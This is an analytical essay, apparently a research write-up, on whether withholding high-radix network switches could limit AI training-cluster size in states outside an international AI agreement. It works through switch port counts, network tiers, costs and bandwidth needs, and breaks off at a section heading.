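# Withholding network switches to limit AI clusters in states outside an AI agreement

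## What switches do in an AI cluster, and the argument for withholding them

An AI cluster is a set of accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Training adjusts an AI model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model does its task well. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of accelerators running for weeks or months. Network switches pass data between the accelerators. Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and a few other companies supply most of these switches or the chips inside them. If states one day agree to limit AI development, they could use this concentration of supply to keep clusters small in a state outside the agreement, by refusing to sell it switches.

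No such agreement exists yet, so the evidence on whether withholding switches would work comes from clusters that companies have already built and from US export controls on China. China is much larger and more capable than most states that might stay outside one.

### Why one training run needs many accelerators

The plainest reason is that large training runs take years on a small number of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, running at half their peak speed, would take about a week to finish a run of 10^22 arithmetic operations and two years to finish one of 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the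 same sixteen chips would have needed six years.

Memory is the other reason. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 25 of them before training starts. Training also has to store pending corrections to each parameter and running averages of past corrections. With a common training method, the total comes to about sixteen bytes per parameter, which would fill 200 H100s.

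So developers divide the work, and how they divide it determines what the accelerators must exchange. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Each group computes a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to move each parameter. The groups then add their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, make the same correction to every copy, and start the next step. A long run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

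When one copy of the model is too big for one accelerator, developers split the copy as well. They can give each accelerator a few of the model's layers, and each then passes its intermediate results to the next. Or they can split the arithmetic inside each layer, which demands far more of the network because the accelerators must swap partial results several times per layer. In all these schemes, an accelerator may have to sit idle until its neighbours' results arrive. A slow network therefore lowers utilisation, the share of an accelerator's peak calculating speed that a training run uses.

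### From one accelerator to another

Accelerators in different servers exchange their shares of a gradient during training. The sending server's network card reads the data directly from its accelerator's memory, and the receiving server's card writes it directly into the other accelerator's memory, bypassing the servers' main processors. This is called remote direct memory access, or RDMA. InfiniBand, a low-latency networking standard whose current switches come almost entirely from Nvidia, supports RDMA natively. Ethernet, the standard in offices and ordinary data centres, supports it through an additional protocol called RoCE.

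The card cuts the data into packets, typically a few thousand bytes or less, and gives each a header with the destination's address. Over all but short distances, a transceiver, a small module at the end of the cable, turns the electrical signal into light and sends it down a fibre. The packet then reaches a port on a switch. The part that matters here is the switch chip, the integrated circuit that reads the header, finds the port that leads towards that address, and sends the packet out through it. If several packets need the same port at once, the chip holds some of them in a small buffer. If the buffer fills, the senders must pause, or the chip drops packets and the senders resend them. An all-reduce cannot finish until its last packet arrives, so congestion in one part of a cluster can hold up thousands of accelerators.

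People compare switches on bandwidth (how much data they move per second), latency (how long a packet takes to get through) and radix (how many ports a switch chip offers at a given speed). Radix and port speed trade off against each other, so a chip that forwards 51.2 terabits per second can serve 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second or 128 ports at 400.

Large clusters have far more accelerators than any one switch has ports. Builders therefore arrange switches in tiers, called a Clos network or fat tree, so that many small switches act as one large one. A packet goes up from the switch nearest its server to a switch in a higher tier, then back down to one near its destination. The number of ports on each switch, called its radix, determines how many accelerators a given number of tiers can connect.

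### Scale-up and scale-out

That journey crossed the scale-out network, which joins servers or racks into a cluster and usually runs on InfiniBand or Ethernet. Most large clusters also have a much faster scale-up network, which joins the accelerators within a server, a rack or a few racks. The best-known form is NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary link. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, 72 accelerators in one rack communicate through NVLink switches. Each accelerator has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. A 400-gigabit network card provides 0.1 terabytes per second by the same count, one eighteenth as much. Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic, such as the partial results within a layer, on the scale-up network and send gradients over the scale-out network.

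Some designs don't rely on separate switches. In a direct-connect network, the accelerators link to one another in a fixed pattern, such as a mesh or a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around), and pass data from neighbour to neighbour. Google has long connected its TPU accelerators this way.

"Withholding switches" could mean refusing to sell several different products: InfiniBand switches, high-port-count Ethernet switches, the bare chips from which another firm could build its own switches, or NVLink switches. NVLink switches are mostly sold inside Nvidia's servers and racks, so refusing to sell them is hard to distinguish from refusing to sell the accelerators.

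### How proposed agreements would treat outsiders

A haven is a state outside an AI agreement that hosts AI development the agreement would forbid or limit. None exists now because there is no such agreement, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that companies that rent out computing power, and the developers who use it, may move to jurisdictions with lower standards. An article in Lawfare predicts an "offshoring" of AI much like that of private fortunes.

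In one of the earliest detailed plans, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, as meeting minimum standards. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They would also refuse to export AI inputs to those jurisdictions, with specialised chips as the main example. To stop a buyer refused by one member from turning to another, the paper points to the "no undercut" policy of existing export control groups, such as those for missile and chemical weapons technology. It also suggests making these trade rules a condition of certification. A member that failed to enforce them would then risk losing its own certification, so it would have less reason to leave enforcement to others. This makes the arrangement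 somewhat fragile, because the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave.

Later proposals have mostly kept the export side of this and focused it on chips. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposes that members use export controls to restrict non-members' access to high-end hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would have the same effect. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar restriction without a treaty. States would act out of self-interest to keep AI chips from "rogue actors", a term they use to include small pariah states.

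The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to covering switches, though not by name. It defines AI hardware to include networking equipment, but its article on sales does not use that term. That article sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. It also bars selling non-members other "advanced computer chips", meaning anything made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, unless the agreement's technical body authorises and tracks the sale. High-end switch chips use much finer processes, so on a natural reading they need authorisation too, though the drafters probably did not have them in mind. The draft's definition of a cluster does depend on the network, since chips in different places count as one cluster if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second.

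Network switches have had little attention in such proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight of them, and its tables have no entry for withholding switches. Three of the eight include export controls on AI chips, and one of these, the draft by Scher and colleagues, extends the controls to other chips. Five would restrict bandwidth or latency, but as a condition on facilities already under supervision.

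The closest published proposal is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which suggests "compute caps" enforced through networking. An accelerator would communicate at full speed with a pre-authorised set of others and only very slowly with anything else, so its owner could use it but could not add it to a giant cluster. Sastry and colleagues find this attractive because it is narrower than denying people chips altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such fixed sets in its plan for a "pause button". But these limits have to be designed into the accelerator before it is sold, so they would not affect a haven that already owns ordinary accelerators. Withholding switches also targets communication between accelerators, but requires no change to the chips.

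*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a scenario in which that might matter. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign an agreement and some weaker states do not. One of the weaker states already has enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build the facilities to house them. Chip controls have failed by that point, but the state has not yet connected the chips into a cluster.

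### Three things a cap could mean

The phrase "capping cluster size" can refer to a hard cap, a cost penalty or a delay, which differ greatly in strength. Under a hard cap, the haven cannot get more than a certain number of accelerators to work usefully on one run, however much it spends. Under a cost penalty, it can still build the large cluster, but it has to buy extra switches and cables or accept lower utilisation. If utilisation drops from 40% to 20%, the same run needs twice the accelerators or twice the time. A delay leaves the cluster's size and eventual cost roughly unchanged, but the haven gets the cluster later, after it has found another supplier or redesigned its network.

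The effect of a hard cap on cluster size depends on where it is set. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations, the level above which their draft bans training, in about twelve days, so a cap at that size would do nothing to enforce their threshold. It would be a serious obstacle to a run a hundred times larger, which would take more than three years. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so a cluster at the cap could train a more capable model each year unless research on algorithms also stops.

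Even a delay of a few months can matter to an agreement. In Finke's scenario, the haven's building work prompts members to withdraw so that they can resume development and stay ahead of it. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a lack of switches added six months to that, the haven would need about ten months, and members could wait longer before deciding whether to leave.

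### The argument in six premises

The case for withholding switches rests on six claims. For a hard cap, all six must hold with few exceptions, because one adequate source of switches is enough to break the cap. Withholding switches can still raise costs or cause delays if some of the claims are only partly true.

1. Large clusters need high-radix switches. Without them a builder cannot join tens of thousands of accelerators into one system, whether by stacking smaller switches in more tiers or by linking accelerators directly.
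2. Training needs the bandwidth those switches provide. Over slower links, accelerators would spend so much of their time waiting that adding more of them would achieve little.
3. The few suppliers can refuse together. The companies that make the switches and switch chips, and the governments with authority over them, would all have to stop selling to the haven at about the same time, with nobody stepping in to take the lost business.
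4. Older or ordinary Ethernet cannot stand in. Ethernet switches are in data centres all over the world, including many that have nothing to do with AI, so the equipment a haven could buy freely or second-hand must be too slow, or have too few ports, to serve instead.
5. Chinese makers cannot or will not fill the gap. Which verb applies depends on who signs. Scher and colleagues and Finke both place China inside the agreement, and then the claim is that Beijing would hold back Huawei and its other manufacturers. If China stays outside, the claim has to be that those firms lack the technology or the spare output.
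6. Members can enforce the refusal. They would have to keep switches from reaching the haven through resellers, shell companies and third countries, including switches that someone first bought for an office network or an ordinary data centre.

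## How the number of ports on a switch limits the size of a cluster

The first premise is that a builder with only small switches cannot join tens of thousands of accelerators into one system. Counting ports is a large part of testing this premise.

### Making large switches out of small ones

Six switch chips with 64 ports each can be connected to act as one 128-port switch, with every port running at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Four of the chips each use 32 ports for outside connections and 32 for links to the other two chips, which join the four together. One new chip with 128 ports can replace all six and costs far less than they do. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*, which covers the launch of a Broadcom chip in June 2025, gives this six-for-one ratio as the reason cloud companies want each new generation early.

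A Clos network does the same thing on the scale of a building. Take switches with k ports each. In every tier except the top, a switch points half its ports down towards the accelerators and half up, so there is as much bandwidth going up as coming in. Top-tier switches have nothing above them and point all k ports down. A single switch serves k accelerators. With two tiers, each top switch can reach k bottom switches, and each of those serves k/2 accelerators, which makes k²/2. Every further tier multiplies the total by k/2 again, so a network of n tiers connects at most

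2 × (k/2)^n accelerators.

The number of switches follows from the same picture. If there are N accelerators, N links enter each tier from below. A lower-tier switch takes k/2 of them, so each lower tier needs 2N/k switches, while the top tier needs only N/k. For n tiers, that adds up to

(2n − 1) × N/k switches.

This holds exactly when the network is full, and also for a partly filled one if the numbers divide evenly.

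Published figures agree with both formulas, with one exception. For a 144-port InfiniBand switch, an Nvidia datasheet gives a two-tier limit of 10,368 network cards, which equals 144²/2. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) counts the switches in conventional networks for 32,768 and 65,536 GPUs, with 64, 128 and 256 ports per switch, and the second formula reproduces all six totals. The exception is *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), which puts the three-tier limit at 16 million endpoints where the formula gives about 33 million for 512-port switches, but no cluster is anywhere near either limit.

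The first formula sets no upper limit on cluster size. With fewer ports per switch, each added tier multiplies the maximum size by a smaller factor, but that factor is still 32 with 64-port switches. A builder can always make up for missing ports by adding tiers, so the premise depends on how much those tiers cost.

### The switches on sale in 2026

Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switch chip, from 2022, forwards 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). That is enough for 64 ports at 800 Gb/s or, as Broadcom advertised at launch, 256 ports at 200 Gb/s. Tomahawk 6 doubles that capacity. According to Broadcom (2026), it was shipping in volume by March 2026, with either 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s or 1,024 lanes of 100 Gb/s.

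Competitors are at most about a year behind. Nvidia is delivering its own 102.4 Tb/s Ethernet switch, Spectrum-6, to operators of large clusters. In June, Marvell (2026) announced the Teralynx T100, which has the same capacity and up to 512 ports, with customer samples due that quarter. Cisco announced a 102.4 Tb/s chip in February, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026). The port counts below for Nvidia's Ethernet switches come from Nvidia's *Accelerated Ethernet Switching for AI and the Cloud*.

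| Switch or switch chip | Capacity | Ports at 800 Gb/s | Ports at 200 Gb/s | Most accelerators in two tiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 Tb/s | 64 | 256 | 32,768 at 200 Gb/s |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tb/s | 128 | 512 | 131,072 at 200 Gb/s |
| Nvidia Spectrum-4 | 51.2 Tb/s | 64 | 256 | 32,768 at 200 Gb/s |
| Nvidia Spectrum-6 | 102.4 Tb/s | 128 | 512 | 131,072 at 200 Gb/s |
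| Nvidia Quantum-X800 (InfiniBand, whole switch) | 115.2 Tb/s | 144 | – | 10,368 at 800 Gb/s |
| Marvell Teralynx T100 | 102.4 Tb/s | – | 512 | 131,072 at 200 Gb/s |

Marvell's older Teralynx 10 is in the same 51.2 Tb/s class as Tomahawk 5. Nvidia also sells a box with 2,048 ports at 200 Gb/s, but it contains four Spectrum-6 chips, and the ports use the chips' entire capacity, leaving none to connect the chips to each other. The box therefore counts as four 512-port switches in the formulas.

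In mid-2025, The Next Platform reported that Broadcom's next switch chip, the 204.8 Tb/s Tomahawk 7, was about two years away. With 1,024 ports at 200 Gb/s each, it would allow a two-tier network to connect up to 524,288 accelerators. The gap between the best switches and those a state outside the agreement already owns would therefore grow over time.

### Linking 131,072 accelerators

Broadcom promoted its Tomahawk 6 switch chip with the example of a cluster of 131,072 accelerators, each with a 200 Gb/s network connection. A cluster of this size exactly fills a two-tier network of 512-port switches. In one scenario, members of an agreement withhold the newest switch chips, and a state outside the agreement uses 51.2 Tb/s chips. In another, they withhold those too, and the state falls back on 12.8 Tb/s switches with 64 ports, such as Nvidia's SN4700.

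| Switch capacity | Ports at 200 Gb/s | Tiers | Switches | Links between switches | Most switches on one path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 102.4 Tb/s | 512 | 2 | 768 | 131,072 | 3 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 256 | 3 | 2,560 | 262,144 | 5 |
| 12.8 Tb/s | 64 | 4 | 14,336 | 393,216 | 7 |

The 51.2 Tb/s chip needs a third tier because two tiers can connect at most 32,768 accelerators. Three tiers of the 64-port switch can connect at most 65,536, so it needs a fourth. According to The Next Platform, Broadcom says the older of the chips in the first two rows needs 3.3 times as many switches as the newer one, which matches the ratio of 2,560 to 768. A cluster with 800 Gb/s per accelerator, which the newest accelerators have, would need four times as many switches in every row.

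The four-tier network needs 14,336 switches instead of 768, but its cost rises by much less than that ratio because the old switches are much smaller. The number of ports is a better measure of cost, and it rises from three per accelerator in the two-tier network to seven in the four-tier one. If every link is optical, the number of transceivers rises from four per accelerator to eight. Wang and colleagues assumed prices of $694 per switch port and $199 per transceiver for 400 Gb/s equipment. At those prices, the network costs about $2,900 per accelerator with two tiers, $4,700 with three and $6,500 with four. The haven would pay roughly $3,600 more per accelerator, or $470 million for the whole cluster. H100s have typically sold for about $25,000 to $30,000 each, so the extra cost is perhaps an eighth of the price of the accelerators. The network prices are a few years old, and nobody knows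 what a haven would pay for old switches once it began buying them by the thousand.

Power use also rises with the number of tiers. According to Nvidia's hardware manual, a single-chip Spectrum-6 switch typically draws between 1.96 and 3.94 kilowatts, depending on its optics and cooling, so 768 of them would draw 1.5 to 3 megawatts. Broadcom estimates that the three-tier network of older chips uses about twice as much power as the two-tier one, and that optics use about 70% of a network's power. A four-tier network would draw 26 megawatts under the assumptions in Wang and colleagues (18 watts per switch port and 9 per transceiver). Those assumptions are again for 400 Gb/s equipment, so the true number is probably lower. For comparison, 131,072 H100s at 700 watts each draw 92 megawatts, not counting servers or cooling.

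Extra tiers also add delay, because messages pass through more switches. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks on which OpenAI and Microsoft train their largest models. In one cluster, a tiny message took 5.09 microseconds between two network cards on the same switch and 6.54 microseconds when it had to go up a tier and back, or about 0.7 microseconds for each additional switch. At that rate, a path through seven switches would take about 3 microseconds longer than a path through three, though older switches may be slower. Khashab and colleagues note that a transfer of a few to tens of megabytes takes around 100 microseconds at 800 Gb/s, so an extra 3 microseconds would slow each transfer only slightly. The delay would matter more for operations that pass many small messages in sequence. Congestion looks like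 a bigger problem, since Khashab and colleagues report that switches that are slow to spread traffic across links build up queues that delay the slowest packets by about 20 microseconds.

More links also mean more failures. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei, cites a figure of five years between failures for a single link. At that rate, the two-tier cluster would lose a link every ten minutes and the four-tier cluster every five. But the additional links all run between switches, where failures do the least harm. Araujo and colleagues found that such links dropped out constantly during a very large training job with almost no effect on its speed, because the network cards spread each transfer over many paths and stop using a failed one within tens of microseconds. They also rebooted four upper-tier switches during a job on 75,000 GPUs, and in the case they describe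 in detail, the reboot itself had no effect on the job. Failures did more harm on the links between network cards and their first switches. When a faulty transceiver interrupted a handful of these, a job on 50,000 GPUs ran about 25% slower for a minute. Every design in the table has the same number of these links, 131,072.

This resilience depends on a new protocol, MRC, which the companies built into recent network cards. Araujo and colleagues say that many of these failures would previously have interrupted training. The additional failures would therefore disrupt training much more in a haven that had old cards as well as old switches.

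The extra tiers would also delay getting the cluster running. Khashab and colleagues describe the network as perhaps the hardest part of an AI data centre to get working quickly, because technicians have to connect hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and dust from the building site can spoil the connectors. Going from two tiers to four triples the number of cables between switches. The length of the delay surely depends on how many technicians the haven has.

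### Getting more out of small switches

A builder can make better use of the old switches than in a four-tier network by splitting each accelerator's bandwidth among several separate networks, called planes. Araujo and colleagues consider accelerators with 800 Gb/s network cards, connected by 51.2 Tb/s switch chips. If each card has a single 800 Gb/s port, the switch chip has 64 ports, and a three-tier network can connect at most 65,536 accelerators. If each card instead has eight 100 Gb/s ports, each connected to a different plane, the same chip has 512 ports, and every plane can reach 131,072 accelerators with two tiers. This design needs three-fifths of the switches and two-thirds of the optics that a three-tier network would.

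Splitting a network into planes does not by itself require more switches. Eight planes mean eight networks to build, but each switch has eight times as many ports, and the two effects cancel. The builder needs fewer switches overall because the network has one fewer tier.

The same method works on old equipment. A 12.8 Tb/s switch has 64 ports at 200 Gb/s but 128 at 100 Gb/s. With two planes of 100 Gb/s, the haven could connect its 131,072 accelerators in three tiers, using 10,240 switches instead of 14,336. At constant prices per unit of bandwidth, this would remove about half of the additional cost. Switches with 32 ports at 100 Gb/s have been common in data centres since the mid-2010s, and four tiers of them can also connect 131,072 accelerators (2 × 16^4). Two such planes would need 57,344 switches and would be very difficult to run.

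Planes only help if each card spreads its traffic evenly over them. Older protocols keep each transfer on one path, which can more easily overload the slower links of a plane. MRC addresses this problem, and its specification is open to anyone, but the cards that Araujo and colleagues ran it on come from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Software can also assign whole transfers to different planes, though Khashab and colleagues consider this too coarse to balance traffic well. To prevent the haven from balancing traffic well across planes, members would have to withhold recent network cards as well as switches, and the haven could still assign whole transfers in software.

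Builders can also oversubscribe a tier, giving it less bandwidth going up than it receives from below. If each bottom switch in a two-tier network of k-port switches has r times as many ports facing down as up, the network connects k² × r/(r + 1) accelerators instead of k²/2. At a ratio of three to one, 256-port switches connect 49,152 accelerators rather than 32,768. Oversubscription can't more than double the size of the network, so it could not by itself bring a two-tier network of 256-port switches to 131,072 accelerators.

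Oversubscription saves more switches. Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs, described in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), has three tiers in each building and oversubscribes the connections between zones. The ratio was seven to one in the network that trained Meta's Llama 3 models, and Meta has since reduced it to 2.8 to one to provide more bandwidth for training at larger scale. In the worked example with 51.2 Tb/s chips, oversubscribing the top tier at seven to one would cut the number of switches from 2,560 to about 1,680, and 2.8 to one would cut it to about 1,900. A haven short of switches might well choose a higher ratio and accept some lost utilisation.

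### Clusters that need fewer switches

The networks described so far let every accelerator reach every other through switches alone. Training traffic is much more regular than the arbitrary traffic these networks can carry, and several designs use this regularity to leave out switches. If these designs work well enough, a haven might not need a large Clos network.

The smallest change is the rail-only layout that Wang and colleagues propose. Each server holds eight accelerators, numbered one to eight. Accelerators with the same number share a network, called a rail, and no switch connects one rail to another. Data bound for another rail first moves over NVLink to the accelerator on that rail in the same server. Each rail in the worked example has only 16,384 accelerators, so with 256-port switches it needs two tiers instead of three, and the whole cluster needs 1,536 switches instead of 2,560.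 With 64-port switches, the total falls from 14,336 to 10,240.

Wang and colleagues report larger savings, up to 77% of the network's cost. But their switch counts hold only if 256 GPUs share each scale-up network, far more than the eight in an ordinary server or the 72 in Nvidia's rack. With eight-GPU servers and 64-port switches, their 32,768-GPU cluster would save no switches, because each rail would still need three tiers.

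Rail-only networks are worst at all-to-all traffic, in which every accelerator sends different data to every other. This traffic arises mainly in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks spread over the cluster. Wang and colleagues calculate that the detour over NVLink makes all-to-all exchanges 8.2% slower on servers with Nvidia's A100 accelerators and 11.2% slower with H100s. These exchanges made up 27% of the traffic in the model they examined, so the whole run would slow by less. Companies have built rail-only clusters. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes one with AMD accelerators, which loses a little speed unless the software avoids traffic between rails.

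Google's TPU clusters connect accelerators in a three-dimensional torus without using switch chips, so the number of ports on a switch chip doesn't limit the size of the cluster. Each accelerator has six links, to its neighbours left and right, front and back, and above and below, and passes on data meant for others. Google's TPU v4 pods join 4,096 accelerators this way, using 48 optical circuit switches to connect blocks of 64. These switches steer beams of light from one fibre to another and don't read packets, so they don't contain the kind of chip that Broadcom or Marvell sells. Operators also use them to divide the pod into smaller tori.

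The drawback of a torus is that data may have to make more hops: up to 24 with 4,096 accelerators, compared with at most six in a three-tier Clos network. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long common operations take on each layout. The torus is faster at all-gather, in which every accelerator collects data from all the others, because each accelerator has six links to receive on instead of one. It is slower at all-reduce and all-to-all once enough accelerators take part. The paper's formula implies that, with links of equal speed, a large all-to-all takes twice as long on a torus as on a Clos network at 4,096 accelerators, and over six times as long at 131,072.

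Those ratios matter less than they might seem to. McClure and colleagues point out that a single operation in today's training runs generally involves fewer than a hundred accelerators, and that at that size the torus is often as good or better. Their model also leaves out congestion and the ability of optical switches to rearrange the torus. Google's years of training frontier models on TPUs are better evidence that the torus is good enough than any formula.

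A harder problem for a haven is that its accelerators must be able to forward other accelerators' data without interrupting their own calculations. Google designed TPUs to do this. A haven with a stockpile of ordinary Nvidia servers could not give them this ability by rearranging cables. *ACOS* (2026) describes a possible way round the problem, in which cheap optical switches with very few ports connect GPUs into rings of adjustable size, using parts already on the market. Its simplest design has 16 GPUs. There are also plans for whole data centres, but unbuilt designs are much weaker evidence than Google's working pods.

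Huawei's UB-Mesh replaces the torus with a full mesh. Each rack holds 64 accelerators in eight rows of eight, and every accelerator has a direct link to all the others in its row and column. Sixteen racks connect in the same way in a four-by-four grid, making a pod of 1,024 accelerators. The design relies on most traffic being local. In a two-trillion-parameter model that Liao and colleagues analysed, about 97% of the data came from kinds of parallelism that developers can keep among nearby accelerators. Gradients, which have to travel furthest, made up 1.3%. A full mesh also handles all-to-all traffic better than a torus, since data needs at most one stop to cross a two-dimensional mesh.

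Liao and colleagues report that UB-Mesh uses 98% fewer high-radix switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a Clos network, and trains models at most 7% more slowly. The performance figures come from Huawei's simulations and the cost figures from its internal numbers. The comparison also favors UB-Mesh because the Clos network connects every accelerator port to a high-radix switch, so these switches also carry the heavy local traffic that most clusters would put on a scale-up network.

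UB-Mesh is weaker for traffic that leaves the rack, and training a model on very long texts sends more traffic out of the rack. Huawei still uses a Clos network of high-radix switches to connect pods, partly so that operators can divide the cluster freely among customers. Each rack also contains 72 small switch chips, so a cluster of 8,192 accelerators would have 9,216 of them. These chips are easier to make than a Tomahawk 6, but the design still requires a manufacturer that can make them and one that can make accelerators with the right links built in.

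### Limiting ports instead of port counts

Withholding switches with many ports would make a large cluster more expensive and probably slower to build, but a state outside the agreement could still build a cluster of any size if it had enough smaller switches.

To set a hard cap, members would have to limit the total number of ports the haven can obtain, however many ports each switch has. A thousand old 64-port switches have 64,000 ports, enough to connect 12,800 accelerators at 200 Gb/s in a three-tier network, which uses five ports per accelerator. On the assumptions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 12,800 H100s would finish a training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about a day, and a run a hundred times larger in about three months. A cluster of 1,024 H100s, which could reach the limit in under two weeks, needs only 48 of these switches.

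## How much network bandwidth training and inference need

A haven with only small or old switches can still build a large cluster, but each accelerator in it may get a slower connection. The second premise is that slow connections would leave accelerators idle for so long that adding more would achieve little. Whether that is true depends heavily on the kind of work, because accelerators exchange data many times a second for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

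### What each kind of parallelism sends

**Tensor parallelism** splits the arithmetic inside each layer across a group of accelerators. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the accelerators must add up their partial results before the next calculation can start. They usually do this twice per layer on the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and twice on the backward pass, which produces the gradients. The accelerators mostly have to wait for these sums, so developers keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up network.

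**Pipeline parallelism** divides the model by layers. For each token, a group of accelerators sends one list of numbers to the next group on the forward pass and gets one back on the backward pass. This small amount of data goes to a single neighbour, so it can cross the scale-out network. The main drawback is that later groups sit idle until their first tokens arrive. To shorten the wait, developers split each step's data into micro-batches and send them through one after another.

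**Data parallelism** sends gradients between copies of the model over the scale-out network, usually once per training step. The amount of data sent depends on how many parameters the model has, not on how many tokens it processes.

**Expert parallelism** spreads a mixture-of-experts model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, over many accelerators. At each expert layer, a small part of the model called the router picks a few experts for each token. The accelerators send the tokens to the ones holding those experts, which then send back the results. Developers try to keep this all-to-all traffic on the scale-up network too, but the experts often don't fit in one server.

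### A worked example from Llama 3

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Other developers have since done much larger training runs, but Meta published enough detail to check the arithmetic.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main stage of training used 16,384 H100s. Tensor parallelism split each layer across the eight GPUs in a server, and pipeline parallelism divided the layers among 16 servers, so each copy of the model took 128 GPUs and there were 128 copies. Each step processed about 16 million tokens, or 131,072 per copy. Each GPU averaged 400 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of 41%.

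Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. One step, with 405 billion parameters and 16.8 million tokens, therefore took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which the cluster completed in 6.2 seconds.

Each GPU held 1/128 of the parameters, or about 3.2 billion. At two bytes each, their gradients take up 6.3 gigabytes. In an all-reduce, each GPU must receive nearly twice that amount, about 13 gigabytes per step, because it first collects contributions to its share of the sums and then collects the other GPUs' finished sums.

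Meta actually sent more. It added the gradients in 32-bit form, which takes about 13 gigabytes for the first half of the exchange alone, and then sent updated parameters in place of finished sums. If those were in 16-bit form, the total was about 19 gigabytes. Network speeds are in gigabits, and a byte is eight bits, so the transfers would take:

| Connection per GPU | Time for 13 GB | Whole step without overlap | Time for 19 GB | Whole step without overlap |
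| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Gb/s (Meta's) | 0.25 s | 6.5 s | 0.4 s | 6.6 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 1.0 s | 7.2 s | 1.5 s | 7.7 s |
| 25 Gb/s | 4.0 s | 10.2 s | 6.0 s | 12.2 s |

If the transfers could overlap completely with calculation, even 25 Gb/s would be just enough. But a developer who adds up gradients over several micro-batches can't send the totals until the last micro-batch reaches its backward pass. If each copy handled its 16 text sequences one at a time, that last backward pass would take roughly a quarter of a second, since the backward pass is about two-thirds of the work. Sending the 13 gigabytes at 400 Gb/s would take about as long. At 100 Gb/s most of the transfer would happen after the calculation had finished, and at 25 Gb/s nearly all of it would. Sending updated parameters is easier to overlap with calculation, since the next step can begin with the first layers while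 the others arrive.

On these numbers, Llama 3's training would have been perhaps 10% to 25% slower with a quarter of the bandwidth, and would have taken up to twice as long with a sixteenth.

A similar calculation puts the tensor traffic at about 240 gigabytes per GPU per step, 19 times as much as the gradients. NVLink carries that in about half a second, but a 400 Gb/s connection would need nearly five seconds and a 100 Gb/s connection 19 seconds. The result above therefore holds only for a haven that already has servers with a fast scale-up network inside.

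The example leaves out pipeline traffic, which shares the same network cards and adds 1 to 9 gigabytes per GPU, depending on how finely Meta divided the layers, though it is spread over the whole step. It also leaves out congestion, failures and slow machines, which would all make the real figures worse, and a later stage of training on much longer texts, in which GPUs working on different parts of the same text also exchanged data. The 6.2 seconds already include any time the GPUs spent waiting for data at 400 Gb/s.

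Meta's network is some evidence that the arithmetic is roughly right. Its top tier was oversubscribed seven to one, so each GPU would have had only about 57 Gb/s if all of them had sent data through that tier at once. Meta arranged the work to keep most traffic below that tier, and still reached 41% utilization.

### Why larger clusters need faster links

The example also shows what the answer depends on. If each GPU holds P parameters, performs F operations per second and has a connection of B bytes per second, and each copy processes T tokens per step, then sending 16-bit gradients takes 4P/B seconds and the calculation takes 6PT/F. Dividing one by the other gives

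transfer time ÷ calculation time = 2F / (3BT).

Model size cancels out of the ratio, leaving the number of tokens each copy of the model processes between exchanges. For Llama 3 at 400 Gb/s, the ratio is 4%.

If the cluster of 131,072 accelerators from the previous section trained the same model with the same 16 million tokens per step, it would run 1,024 copies of the model with 16,384 tokens each. The ratio would rise to 33% at 400 Gb/s and 130% at 100 Gb/s. At 100 Gb/s, the GPUs would spend longer exchanging gradients than calculating them. Faster accelerators also raise the ratio.

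A developer can restore the old ratio by processing eight times as many tokens per step. This works only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens barely improve the gradient and the computation spent on them is mostly wasted. The bandwidth a large cluster needs depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows as models improve, and that growth is poorly understood.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive

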